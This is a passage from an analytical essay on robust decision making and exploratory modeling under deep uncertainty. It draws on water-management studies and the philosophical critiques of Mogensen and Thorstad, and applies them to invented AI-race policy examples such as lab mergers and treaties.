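An analyst also has to decide whose failure counts. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (Reed, 2020) describes work on the Colorado River in which neighboring farmers with similar water rights were vulnerable to very different conditions. A model that treats agriculture as a single user can't show this. *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems* (Hadjimichael, 2026) finds that the main cause of shortages differs between users and depends on how severe a shortage has to be before it counts. Similarly,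 an AI race treaty could protect the two leading countries in most futures but fail to protect the others.

### Other ranges and distributions

RDM analysts usually treat all futures as equally likely at the start and let the people affected say later which ones they find relevant. The analysts hope that a policy's robustness won't depend on how they generated the futures, as long as the futures are spread evenly over a wide enough range. Modelers call this scenario neutrality.

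In 2020, Julianne Quinn, Reed and other colleagues tested how the source of the futures affects results for the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of users hold water rights. They generated futures from historical records, from reconstructions of the climate before those records began, from climate projections, and from all three together. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the choice of source strongly affected which users ran short of water and which factors managers would be advised to monitor. Ciullo and colleagues say it also changed the robustness scores dramatically.

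This is stronger evidence than an example with arbitrary numbers, because a hydrologist could defend each of the four sources. The change in what to monitor is a particular problem for adaptive policies. If two reasonable ensembles point to different warning signs, a manager who follows one may monitor the wrong sign. Reed concludes that "there is no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems and that analysts should vary the design of the ensemble along with everything else. Quinn and colleagues advise planners to work with several competing hypotheses about the future climate.

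In *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, Reis and Shortridge (2020) studied plans for a reservoir. They ran the RDM analysis four times with different distributions for the uncertain inputs, and judged the plans by the farm water they supplied and by their net present value. Distributions that extended further gave lower robustness scores. The choice of distribution also changed which conditions scenario discovery identified as dangerous. They recommend sampling uniformly from extended ranges.

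That is good advice for finding failures, since a narrow range can hide them, but a wider range doesn't make the scores neutral. In the merger example, extending the range of µ from 10 to 20 adds only futures in which merging raises the risk, and in most of them the risk is tiny under either policy. The share of futures that favors merging falls to 19 percent, but we learn nothing new about when a merger is dangerous.

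The choice of range can even determine which type of policy performs better. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) recount an experiment on airport planning by Kwakkel and colleagues (2012). A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the ensemble covered a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. Building flexibility into a plan costs money, and the flexibility is useful only if conditions change a lot. Since RDM generally recommends both adaptive policies and wide ranges, a critic may reasonably ask how much of the support for adaptive policies comes from the wide ranges.

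The main evidence on the other side comes from McPhail and colleagues' own experiment. They used a well-known hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Too much pollution tips the lake into a damaged state, and nobody knows exactly where the tipping point is. They took 4,611 policies from a search algorithm and evaluated them on 18,000 futures, divided into 300 sets of 20 to 100. Some sets covered the ranges of the five uncertain inputs evenly, some clustered around four very different futures, and some ran in a line from favorable to unfavorable conditions.

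The robustness scores depended heavily on the set of futures, often differing by more than 10 percent, but the ranking of the policies mostly stayed the same. If this held generally, the choice of futures would matter much less than the other studies suggest, because a decision-maker needs to know which policy is better rather than each policy's exact score.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. All the sets came from the same ranges, so the experiment tested the effect of spreading futures differently within those ranges, but not of changing their limits. McPhail and colleagues also ranked the policies on one outcome at a time, such as how often the lake stays below the tipping point. Releasing less pollution improves that outcome in any future, so the policies' ranking can't change much. Merging teams, by contrast, helps in some futures and does harm in others. High average agreement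 over 4,611 policies also doesn't show that the best one remains the best. McPhail and colleagues say that their specific results probably apply only to this case.

Studies of real rivers suggest that rankings are less stable. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examines reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji basin. The designs it identifies as robust differ in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios the analysis uses.

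Ciullo and colleagues offer a way to test whether a ranking is sensitive to such choices. After the usual RDM analysis, they keep all the runs and change only how much each one counts. A run's weight is the probability density that a given belief assigns to its inputs, divided by their density in the original sample. If someone believes that levees usually break about a meter below the top, the runs in which levees break there count for more. The analyst can try any number of beliefs without running the model again.

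A study of the levees on the Po compared doing nothing, raising certain levees and strengthening them under 15 beliefs about the levees' strength. It scored each option by the probability that damage stays below the failure level. In the area that suffers the most damage, strengthening was the best option under all 15 beliefs and in the original analysis. In another area, raising was always best. In two more, the best option switched between raising the levees and doing nothing, depending on how weak the levees were believed to be.

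The most troubling result is for the fifth area, where strengthening came first in the original analysis, with a score of 81 percent against 75 percent for both alternatives, but never came first under the 15 beliefs. All 15 put the level at which a levee was most likely to break between 0.6 and 1.3 meters below its top. The original analysis had assumed that a break was equally likely at any level from the top to 2 meters below it, which sounds like an admission of ignorance. The analysis was meant to suit everybody, but it would have given the wrong answer to anyone who held one of the 15 beliefs.

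Ciullo and colleagues chose the 15 beliefs for simplicity and say a real application should get them from experts. Some of the reversals are between options that were already close, at 74 and 72 percent in one area. The example therefore shows that an even spread of futures can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Reweighting can't supply futures that the ensemble left out. Runs with µ between 0 and 10 can be reweighted to represent a range from 4 to 10, but not one from 0 to 20. Reweighting also gets less reliable as beliefs about more inputs change at once, because a few runs then carry most of the weight. By the standard formula for this loss, changing the belief about one levee leaves the 4,500 runs as informative as about 2,400 equally weighted runs. Independently changing the beliefs about three levees reduces that to about 680, and changing ten reduces it to about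 eight. Reweighting can therefore replace new runs with little loss only when a few inputs matter.

### Other robustness measures

In the merger example, the advice reversed depending on whether the analyst counted futures or looked at the largest regret. To find out how common this is, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared 11 measures in *Robustness Metrics*. They describe each measure as a series of three choices. The analyst first decides whether to use a policy's results as they are, convert them into regret, or record only whether they are acceptable. The analyst then decides which futures to look at, such as the worst one or all of them, and how to combine the results, for instance by averaging them.

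They applied the measures to three cases: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 futures, 19 ways to operate Lake Como in Italy in 28 futures, and 11 flood-protection plans for a fictional Dutch river in 3,000 futures. For each pair of measures, they counted how often both gave two plans the same order, with a separate count for each outcome in the cases that had two.

| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, deaths |
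|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst result and average result | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst result and best result | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Largest regret and shortfall below the policy's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

Measures that sound very different often agree, but not always. On the Dutch river, a planner who cares only about the worst case and one who cares only about the average would rank the plans in almost the same order. In Adelaide, they would disagree on more than half of all pairs, which is more than expected by chance. Nobody could tell from the measures' definitions whether they will agree on a new problem.

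How much the choice of measure matters depends largely on whether the same plans do well in all futures. If one plan is better than another in every future, measures based on the worst, average or best result can't put the other plan ahead. This happens to the merger on the range from 4 to 10. These measures can disagree only if the ranking of plans changes from one future to another. An analyst can check for this before choosing a measure, and if the ranking doesn't change, much of the argument about measures is irrelevant.

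Measures of consistency are an exception. One of the 11 robustness measures adds up how far a policy falls below its own median result in the worse half of futures. A policy that is equally bad everywhere gets a perfect score, which may help explain why this measure almost reversed the regret ranking for irrigation from Lake Como. McPhail and colleagues also note that a measure combining the average with the variance counts unexpectedly good results against a policy. An analyst who wants a policy to be predictable should probably make predictability a separate objective instead of including it in a robustness score.

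Earlier comparisons that McPhail and colleagues review also had mixed results. Herman and colleagues (2015) found that two regret measures tended to agree, but that the choice of measure could significantly affect which option ranked highest. Lempert and Collins (2007) compared RDM with maximizing expected utility and with a precautionary approach, and got similar results from all three.

McPhail and colleagues advise choosing the measure to suit the decision. A city that must never run out of water can count the futures in which supply meets demand. If its main worry is paying for a plant it turns out not to need, regret is the better measure. If a failure would be very serious, the measure should concentrate on bad futures. This helps, but the decision-maker must still decide how much risk is acceptable. In the merger example, moving that limit from 10 percent to 1 percent reversed the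 recommendation.

Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, propose treating the definition of robustness as another uncertain input. They compared classic robustness measures on Lake Como under climate change and found that the system's performance varied considerably with the measure used. They are partly concerned with prediction, because anyone projecting how a lake will fare in 2100 has to guess how its operators will weigh risks by then. A wrong guess will tend to make the projection underestimate how well the operators do.

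A measure differs from an input like µ, however, because a government can decide how much risk it will accept, while nobody can choose how much skill counts in a race. It makes sense to show the government the results under several measures to find out what it wants, but not to average over them, because the average could reflect an attitude that nobody in the government holds.

Some analysts avoid setting an outer range by using info-gap decision theory, which measures how far a best estimate can be wrong before a policy stops being good enough. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), a hostile commentary, objects that when uncertainty is severe the estimate may be little better than a guess, and that the method examines only the futures around it. McPhail and colleagues leave the method out of their comparison for much the same reason. In the merger example, the preferred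 policy would depend on the starting estimate instead of the range. An analyst who started from a µ of 2 would favor merging, and could be wrong by 1.78 before merging stopped being the better policy. One who started from 5 would favor leaving the teams alone.

In practice the two methods may give similar results. The commentary reproduces the abstract of a study by Hall, Lempert and colleagues that applied both to greenhouse gas emissions, with a possible tipping point in the climate. The two methods produced "similar but not identical" recommendations.

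### The list of policies

Robustness scores compare only the policies on the analyst's list. In large problems, analysts often generate that list with a search algorithm, which requires more choices. Many studies search for the best policies in one reference future and then test how robust they are. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) instead searched under several futures, chosen to be relevant to the decision and different from each other. The resulting policies were more robust and offered a wider variety of compromises between objectives.

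Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, varied the search method, the robustness measure and the set of futures together. One method found the best policies for each future separately and then kept the most robust, while the other looked for robust policies from the start. They tried both methods on a proposed dam in northern Australia and on Lake Como, with six robustness measures and two sets of futures. The futures for the 2030s are fairly alike, while those for the 2080s differ much more.

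For the Australian dam in the 2030s, the choice of search hardly mattered. In the 2080s, searching directly for robustness kept the reservoir above its critical level much more reliably, whichever measure was used, but did not clearly improve water supply. At Lake Como in the 2080s, it did better on floods and low water but noticeably worse on supplying users downstream. Huang and colleagues think a few extreme futures may have influenced the search too much.

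The pattern fits the other reruns, since the analyst's choices matter most when the futures differ widely. Under deep uncertainty they usually do, and the futures of an AI race differ at least as much as those of a reservoir. The good agreement some studies report may therefore be least likely in the problems for which people recommend exploratory modeling.

### A different model

All these reruns kept a single model for each case and varied its inputs or the measures used to judge its results. Reed warns that studies of this kind often leave the model itself "tacitly assumed to be credible and relevant", although the rules and institutions in a river basin are hard to represent and change over time. The models in these studies are at least based on measured rainfall, river flows and flood damage. AI race models have no comparable data behind them, and the merger example shows how much changing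 a model's structure can alter its results.

The threshold of 3.78 exists only in the private-information version, because merging never raises the risk in the other two. An analyst who fully explored µ and enmity, but only with private information, would conclude that mergers are dangerous when skill counts for a lot. Changing the model's numbers would not overturn that conclusion, but changing the assumption about what teams know would.

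The calculation also assumes that merged teams don't keep their members' skill. It replaces five teams with two that draw their skill afresh. A merged company might instead keep the skill of its best member. This alternative is easiest to work out for four teams that merge into two pairs, again with private information and enmity at 0.5. If the pairs draw their skill afresh, merging raises the risk whenever µ is above about 3.23. If each pair keeps the better of its members' skills, the winner is as skilled as it would have been without the merger, but it faces less competition and takes more care. If its skill is x, its safety is x/2 instead of x/2.5, up to a maximum of 1. Merging then lowers the risk at every value of µ, and when µ is at least 2.5, the chance of disaster is 41 percent of what it is with four separate teams.

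The danger of merging therefore comes from the assumption that a merger wastes talent, rather than from competition. That assumption may be true of some mergers. But no value of µ or enmity represents a merger that keeps its best people, so varying them can't show how much the result depends on the assumption. Someone has to ask how a merger affects a team's skill and then write a second model.

Defenders of exploratory modeling accept this and recommend ensembles of models with different structures. When a conclusion doesn't hold in all of them, the analyst can report which assumption makes the difference. For the merger, that report would be more useful than any of the percentages in the table, because a regulator could then investigate whether the merging laboratories are likely to lose their best researchers.

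Scoring policies across several models is harder to defend, because the result depends on which models are in the ensemble. Suppose the original merger of five teams into two is tested with µ uniform between 0 and 10 and an equal number of futures for each of the three information assumptions. Merging avoids raising the risk in 79 percent of these futures. That share includes the futures in which nobody knows anyone's skill and µ is at least 2.5, where the risk is zero with or without the merger. Merging lowers the risk in 54 percent of all the futures.

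The analyst might also leave out the version in which teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this version was close to the real state of AI research, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Someone who thinks laboratories have since learned a good deal about their own abilities could reasonably drop it. Merging would then do no harm in 69 percent of futures, or in 38 percent if only the private-information version remained.

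## Whether counting futures brings probabilities back in

In the last example, the merger did no harm in 79, 69 or 38 percent of futures, depending on which models the analyst included. A minister who hears "79 percent" will probably take it as the probability that the merger is safe. Exploratory modelers usually deny that the figure is a probability, since they use the method for problems where nobody can defend one. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this denial is defensible. If they are right, counting futures implicitly puts a uniform prior on whatever the analyst included in the ensemble.

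### A count and a uniform probability

The link between counting and probability is old. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed that planners choose the first step of a long plan by how many good outcomes it leaves open. Suppose an airport has 20 acceptable long-run outcomes. If buying land now keeps 15 of them possible and building a runway now keeps 6, buying land has a robustness of 0.75 and building has a robustness of 0.3. *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, a comment in the journal that published the proposal, describes this as a supplementary criterion for an initial decision.

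Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead and his colleagues knew their rule matches the Laplace criterion, which treats every possibility as equally likely and picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its results, weighted by their probabilities. The two rules pick the same option if an acceptable result is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0.

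An analyst who ranks policies by their share of acceptable futures will always agree with someone who thinks all the futures are equally likely and cares only about whether the result is acceptable. Suppose a treaty gives an acceptable result in 700 of 1,000 futures and a subsidy does so in 600. If each future has a probability of 1/1,000, and an acceptable result has a utility of 1 and any other result has 0, the treaty's expected utility is 0.7 and the subsidy's is 0.6, the same as their shares.

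Averages also depend on how much weight each future gets. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five robustness measures on policies for the European energy transition, and finds it very informative to look at a policy's mean result and the spread around it separately. Both numbers depend on the weights, and a mean over equally weighted futures is an expected value under a uniform probability distribution.

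Weighting futures equally isn't neutral, even when everyone accepts the same range. Suppose a treaty works only if the period of rapid AI progress lasts more than two years, and everyone agrees that it will last between one and four. An analyst who spreads the futures evenly over duration finds that the treaty works in two thirds of them. Another analyst describes the same uncertainty as a speed, the fraction of the period that passes in a year, which ranges from 1/4 to 1. The treaty works only if the speed is below 1/2, so an analyst who spreads the futures evenly over speed finds that it works in one third of them. Both analysts have the same information and use the same range, and nothing in the model favors either description.

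### Counting probabilities instead of futures

Analysts can also test a policy against many probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this version of RDM to the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s and which RDM's developers name as an inspiration. Starr considered every way of assigning probabilities to the states of the world, gave them all equal weight, and chose the option that is best under the largest share of them. He preferred this to the Laplace criterion because he thought a rule that relies on one set of probabilities is too sensitive to that set.

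In the following invented example, a government does not know whether its rival would keep to a treaty. The probability that the rival would comply can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Value if the rival would keep a treaty | Value if it would cheat | Share of probabilities for which it is best | Share for which its expected value is at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty | 10 | 0 | 60% | 70% |
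| Race | 0 | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Fund safety research | 4 | 4 | 7% | 100% |

Starr's rule favors the treaty. RDM usually looks for a policy that is good enough rather than best, and with a minimum of 3 it favors safety research. Mogensen and Thorstad call this second rule robust satisficing. Both rules require someone to measure how much of the set supports each policy, and Starr openly used a uniform probability over probabilities to do it.

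The statistician Leonard Savage objected that such second-order probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. If every probability of the rival's compliance between 0 and 1 gets equal weight, the average is one half. The government then has a definite probability after all, which makes the treaty worth 5, safety research 4 and racing 3.

Mogensen and Thorstad explain the reasoning. Suppose the evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence that the rival will comply, but the government doesn't know which. If it learned that the right figure was 30 percent, it should be 30 percent confident. Its confidence now should therefore be the average of the possible figures, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is to be right. Some philosophers dispute the principle that a rational person always defers to the right figure. But even without that principle, a government that finds the evidence too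 thin to support a probability of compliance would have trouble explaining how the same evidence supports an exact weight for each possible figure.

### Rules that don't count

Some rules need no such weights, but Mogensen and Thorstad explain why a supporter of robustness would find them unattractive. They borrow the picture of a committee in which each member holds one of the probability distributions that the evidence allows. The Liberal rule permits any policy that at least one member thinks best. In Robalino and Lempert's climate study, it would probably permit the tax, the subsidy and the combination, because some member would support each. The Conservative rule permits only what every member thinks best, and would probably permit none of the three.

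Other rules score a policy by its lowest expected utility on the committee, or by a mixture of the lowest and the highest, so only the extreme members count. Two tax policies that do equally well at both extremes would get the same score, even if one did much better under all the moderate views. If the other did slightly better at the extremes, it would win. The complaint about all these rules is that one or two members can decide the matter when many more disagree. That complaint requires a measure of how large each part of the committee is, because "more" has no meaning without one.

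Analysts who count futures face a similar choice. They can judge policies by their worst result or largest regret, which requires no weights. But then a few futures determine which policy ranks best, as in the merger example, so the ranking depends heavily on whether the analyst includes them.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) illustrates this for a method for finding the decision that holds up best under the worst probability distribution in a chosen set. Its example uses 100 simulated values of demand, about 90 from a population with a mean of 10 and the rest from one with a mean of 100. A decision designed to be robust to one set of distributions was less robust to a second set than an ordinary decision that took the sample at face value. The paper concludes that "a decision is only robust with respect to an uncertainty set". A worst-case rule thus avoids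 a prior about what is likely inside the set, but makes the judgment about where the set ends more important.

### Futures as a sample space

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on RDM's behalf. A probability is defined over a sample space, a set of ways things could be of which exactly one is real. A set of probability distributions need not contain exactly one correct member. The philosopher James Joyce holds that incomplete evidence calls for incomplete opinions, which the whole set represents, and that no single distribution in it is the correct one. If he is right, the fact that 60 percent of the set favors a treaty doesn't give anything a 60 percent chance of being true, just as a 60 percent vote in a committee isn't a probability. Savage's objection would then fail, because there would be no unknown correct figure to average over.

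They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Equal weights may seem attractive only because we inadvertently imagine that one of the distributions is correct. RDM's own literature encourages this by describing probabilities as unknown. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote in 2003 that there is "simply no way of knowing the likelihood" of the events that will shape the long-term future, which suggests that such a likelihood exists.

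Analysts cannot give this reply when they count futures, as they usually do. Only one complete future will happen; a rival, for example, will either keep a treaty or break it. Futures therefore form a sample space, and weights on them that add up to one have the form of a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of smuggling in probabilities "harder to evade" here.

The share of futures in which a policy does well is a reason to favor the policy only if those futures represent ways an AI race could go. A defender might object that the share isn't the probability of a true description, because none of the futures in the ensemble is literally true. No real race has teams that draw their skill evenly between 0 and µ. But if the futures therefore don't represent ways the race could go, the share gives no reason to favor the policy.

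A more promising approach is to separate calculating a share from acting on it. Someone looking for lead in a field may take soil samples at even intervals without believing that lead is equally likely everywhere. Similarly, evenly spread runs are a sensible way to search for failures. But someone who picks the policy with the highest share is relying on a prior.

It is easy to go from counting futures to assigning probabilities. *YUKTI* (2026) describes a system that takes a situation written in ordinary language and recommends a decision. The system redraws its assumptions many times and records how often each option is feasible and no other option beats it overall. The paper calls this share the "empirical probability" that the option survives as a sensible choice. The system then considers only options whose share is at least the median. The share is a probability only relative to the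 distribution from which the system draws its assumptions, so if that distribution is a guess, the probability is also a guess.

### Framing a choice without making it

Defenders of RDM often reply that the method does not choose a policy. Lempert, as quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, has described it as "a decision support methodology designed to facilitate problem framing". Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives this defense a philosophical basis. Decision theory usually starts from a finished table, with options in the rows, possible states of the world in the columns and a result in each cell. Helgeson argues that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in drawing up that table, and that decision theorists have given little advice on how to do it.

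One of Helgeson's examples is a simplified version of Boston's water supply. Brown and colleagues (2012) set a goal of a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any year, then calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss it. This divides all possible climates into two states, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Analysts can wait until this point to ask climate scientists for a probability, and they need only one. Scientists can estimate it more credibly than they can produce a detailed forecast. The disadvantage is that "Too Dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a severe one, so the table no longer shows how bad a failure would be.

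This is a good defense here, because nobody has counted futures to draw the line. With more inputs, however, analysts count futures while they are still framing the problem. Groves and Lempert (2007) studied water demand in southern California with 16 uncertain inputs, 24 plans and 500 futures. Scenario discovery produced two boxes, defined by only three of the inputs, that contained 75 percent of the main plan's failures. Groves and Lempert then treated each box as a state in which the plan fails, although the plan met its goal in almost two fifths of the runs inside.

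Those percentages depend on the limits that experts set for each input and on sampling evenly between those limits. Helgeson also notes that widening an input's range makes that input somewhat more likely to appear in a box's description. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Katie Steele recommend roughly the opposite, that when we decide which states to distinguish, we give lower priority to the factors we are most uncertain about. The boxes also describe the failures of one plan the analysts chose, so they may be less suitable for judging the other 23. Helgeson suggests that repeating the analysis with different plans may reduce this bias.

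The framing sometimes determines which options the decision-maker sees. Quinn and colleagues (2017) searched for ways to operate four reservoirs on the Red River in Vietnam, balancing hydropower, irrigation and flood protection for Hanoi. In one version of the problem, they scored each candidate on each objective by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. That score gives every simulation equal weight, and adding more dry years could change it. They found that even subtle changes in the formulation led to quite different shortlists.

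Mogensen and Thorstad reject a clean separation between framing and choosing, because a method's designer can't decide what information to emphasize without assuming something about what a good decision is. They also quote Lempert's claim that robustness and satisficing are particularly appropriate criteria under deep uncertainty, which goes beyond framing. The RAND paper *Are Robustness Measures Robust?* is more restrained, supporting robustness as an aim but criticizing attempts to turn it into a measure that analysts then optimize. Analysts can fairly claim to have left the choice to others if they follow this advice and only map how assumptions lead to results, but not if they publish a ranking by share of futures.

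Another defense treats RDM as a rule of thumb. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that methods for deep uncertainty are heuristics that suit a broad range of institutional decisions. A summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, contrasts these methods with narrow rules such as Cisco's "75% rule", which applies only to decisions about whether to buy a company. A heuristic could work well even if it implied a strange prior, but the evidence for that would be a record of good results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet observe the long-run effects of policies chosen with RDM.

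### What a stated range leaves hidden

Defenders say that even if a range expresses a prior, critics can see and challenge it, which they can't do with a hidden point estimate. The comparison is a little unfair, because point estimates can be stated openly too. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, state their assumption that safety advances at a constant rate, so anyone can dispute it. Exploratory modeling makes it easier to find out what a different assumption would imply. A critic who thinks the rate is 0.9 can look up the result for 0.9 instead of waiting for another paper, and may find that the disagreement doesn't affect the choice of policy.

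Some advocates consider this an ethical matter. Davis (2021), in *A New Ethical Principle for Analysts Who Use Models*, argues that because analysts can now deal with deep uncertainty effectively, they are obliged to tell decision-makers more about it, who can then choose policies that hedge. Lempert, Groves and Fischbach (2013), in *Is it Ethical to Use a Single Probability Density Function?*, connect RDM with Amartya Sen's theory of justice, which gives a central place to public reasoning among people with different values. On this view, an analyst who imposes one probability distribution may be privately settling a question the public ought to debate.

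But a table of ranges leaves out some assumptions that people might want to debate, including any inputs the analyst never varied. Groves and Lempert's 16 inputs all concerned urban water demand, and they held the climate fixed, so a critic could check every range without learning how the plans would do in a drier climate. A table of ranges also doesn't show how inputs are related. If an analyst spreads futures evenly over enmity and secrecy, very hostile rivals are as likely to be open as secretive, which is hard to believe of real governments. Some important assumptions have no range because they aren't numbers, such as the assumption that merging teams wastes their talent.

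A reader also cannot tell from the final ensemble who picked the models or which ones they rejected. Three race models may be all that the analyst could find, or the three that suited a sponsor. For example, readers could not have learned from Robalino and Lempert's ranges that an earlier version of their model was less favorable to the combined policy.

People also differ in their ability to challenge a range. A critic can dispute the statement "we assume a 30 percent chance of cheating" with an argument, but challenging a range in a large simulation may require access to the model, computing time and someone who can run it. A government ministry can probably arrange this, but a small campaign group may not be able to.

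In one respect, a range can conceal more than a point estimate. An analyst who assumes a 30 percent chance of cheating will have to justify that figure. Sampling the chance evenly from 0 to 100 percent and averaging the results implies a 50 percent chance of cheating, but readers may not question that assumption because using the full range looks like modesty. The even spread of levee strengths on the Po was a prior of this kind.

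Reporting thresholds instead of shares is the strongest practical answer. The merger threshold of 3.78 involves no weights, and it stays the same whether the analyst describes the uncertainty by µ, its logarithm or its reciprocal. With dozens of inputs, though, analysts tend to end up reporting shares again, as the density and coverage of a box. A minister also needs some belief about µ to use the threshold, but that judgment about likelihood is then visible to others and made by the person accountable for the decision.

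### The case for a best guess

If a minister has to form a belief about µ anyway, a reader may ask why the analysis didn't start with one. The philosopher John Broome essentially advises starting that way for climate change. He accepts that the evidence doesn't determine a unique probability for every outcome but, according to Mogensen and Thorstad, still recommends using a best guess and maximizing expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values."

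There are good reasons to choose probabilities explicitly and compare policies by expected value. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. Expected value also accounts for how bad a failure is. A policy that narrowly misses its goal in a tenth of futures has the same share of acceptable results as one that causes a catastrophe in a tenth of futures, but nobody should be indifferent between them. And if counting futures implies a prior, it seems better to choose that prior deliberately. It can then include knowledge that equal weighting leaves out, such as an engineer's experience of levees breaking.

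Supporters of robustness worry that the policy that is best under a best guess may be poor or even catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence allows. In the treaty example, if the government's best guess is a 45 percent chance that its rival would comply, the treaty is worth 4.5 and safety research is worth 4. But if the true chance is 20 percent, the treaty is worth only 2, so by choosing the treaty the government has risked a large loss for a small expected gain.

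Broome could answer that the chance might equally be 70 percent, which would make the treaty worth 7, and that a good estimate already allows for errors in both directions. This is correct if the government can judge how likely each error is. Supporters of robustness deny that it can do so under deep uncertainty. They accept expected utility for well-defined risks, so the dispute is about how much the evidence can support.

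A best guess also depends on who makes it. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (Some) Benefit-Cost Concepts Into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, argues that combining everything into a single best estimate can conflict with the different world views and values that people bring to climate decisions. If one minister put the risk of disaster at 1 percent and another put it at 50 percent, the average of 25.5 percent would represent neither minister's view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports uncertainty with five levels of confidence and a ten-point scale of likelihood, on which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

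Broome's advice is therefore most convincing for a single decision-maker who has some relevant knowledge and will take responsibility for the guess. It is less helpful to rival governments negotiating a treaty, because they would have to agree on the probability of disaster before the analysis could begin. A map of what each side would have to believe is more useful to them, even if each side then uses its own best guess.

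### Choosing what is good enough in most futures

RDM's preference for policies that are good enough, rather than best, needs its own justification. Mogensen and Thorstad find one in voting theory by treating each probability distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter supports only its favorite policy, as in plurality voting. Under robust satisficing, each voter supports every policy it finds acceptable, as in approval voting. In both cases, the policy with the most votes wins.

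Approval voting keeps similar options from splitting the vote. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a combined carbon tax and subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. Under plurality voting, the combination wins. But if it is offered in two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide evenly between them, each version gets 30 percent and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would vote for the other too. This matters for policy analysis because the number of options is largely arbitrary. An analyst could list an AI treaty once, or list it ten times with slightly different inspection rules.

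Mogensen and Thorstad show that the advantage depends on a fixed standard of what is acceptable. RDM usually defines that standard by regret, so it changes with the policies being compared. For example, three policies, A, B and C, might have the following chances of disaster in 100 futures.

| Futures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 30 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 20% | 10% | 50% |

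Suppose a policy is acceptable if its risk is within 5 percentage points of the best policy on the list. If only A and B are on the list, A is acceptable in 60 futures and B in 40, so A wins. Adding C makes A unacceptable in the first 30 futures. The totals are now 30 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C, so B wins, even though the risks of A and B haven't changed. With a fixed limit of 10 percent risk, A wins with or without C.

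Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret, arguing that decision-makers want to avoid policies that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding such reversals. They also argue that regret is a poor standard for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it. The same applies to a disaster caused by AI.

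Someone still has to choose the fixed standard, and that choice can change which policy wins. In the treaty example, raising the minimum expected value from 3 to 4.5 cuts approval of safety research from 100 percent to zero, and the treaty wins with 55 percent. The defense also assumes that we can say what share of the voters supports a policy. It therefore explains why counting acceptable results may be better than counting best results, but not why the voters should have equal weight.

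Mogensen and Thorstad think the most serious obstacle is that approval voting may not be the best alternative to plurality voting, since other methods need no standard of acceptability. In one such method, each voter scores every option and the option with the highest total wins. If the voters are futures and the scores are utilities, the winner is always the policy the Laplace criterion selects.

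## Possibilities that no model in the ensemble contains

Analysts can use weights and voting rules to rank policies only across the futures they have listed. Critics object that the list may omit the future that matters, in which case no choice of weights will help.

An ensemble can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, g is the rate at which safety advances, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Suppose an analyst runs the model with g between 0.2 and 0.8. If the true rate is 0.79, the ensemble contains it, but a minister who looks only at averages may pay it little attention. If the true rate is 0.95, no run comes close, but anyone who finds the range too narrow can widen it. If safety advances only when firms spend money on it, no value of g is right, because the model has no link between spending and safety. Someone has to think of that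 link and write a model that includes it.

### What RDM offers against surprise

RDM offers a computer search for counterexamples to guard against unlikely values and odd combinations inside the ranges. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that analysts need this search because the main comparison covers only part of what the ranges allow. The search can't go beyond the limits the analyst has set.

Outside those limits, RDM relies on its participants. Those who distrust a policy can propose other futures, which the analysts then add to the ensemble. Lempert, Popper and Bankes wrote in 2003 that "no one can determine a priori all the factors" that may matter, and they expected users to bring in new ones as the work went on. A participant can also suggest a missing mechanism, if someone has time to model it. This works only for possibilities that a participant knows about, so which ones are added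 depends heavily on whom the analysts invite.

Of these safeguards, only adaptive plans might work against something nobody has imagined, because they respond to what people observe, whatever its cause. Robalino and Lempert's subsidy would end if low-emission technology hadn't reached a fifth of the market after 15 years, and officials wouldn't need to know why. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* similarly argues that organizations that face surprises are typically very adaptive, and that designing one for the greatest efficiency may leave it more vulnerable.

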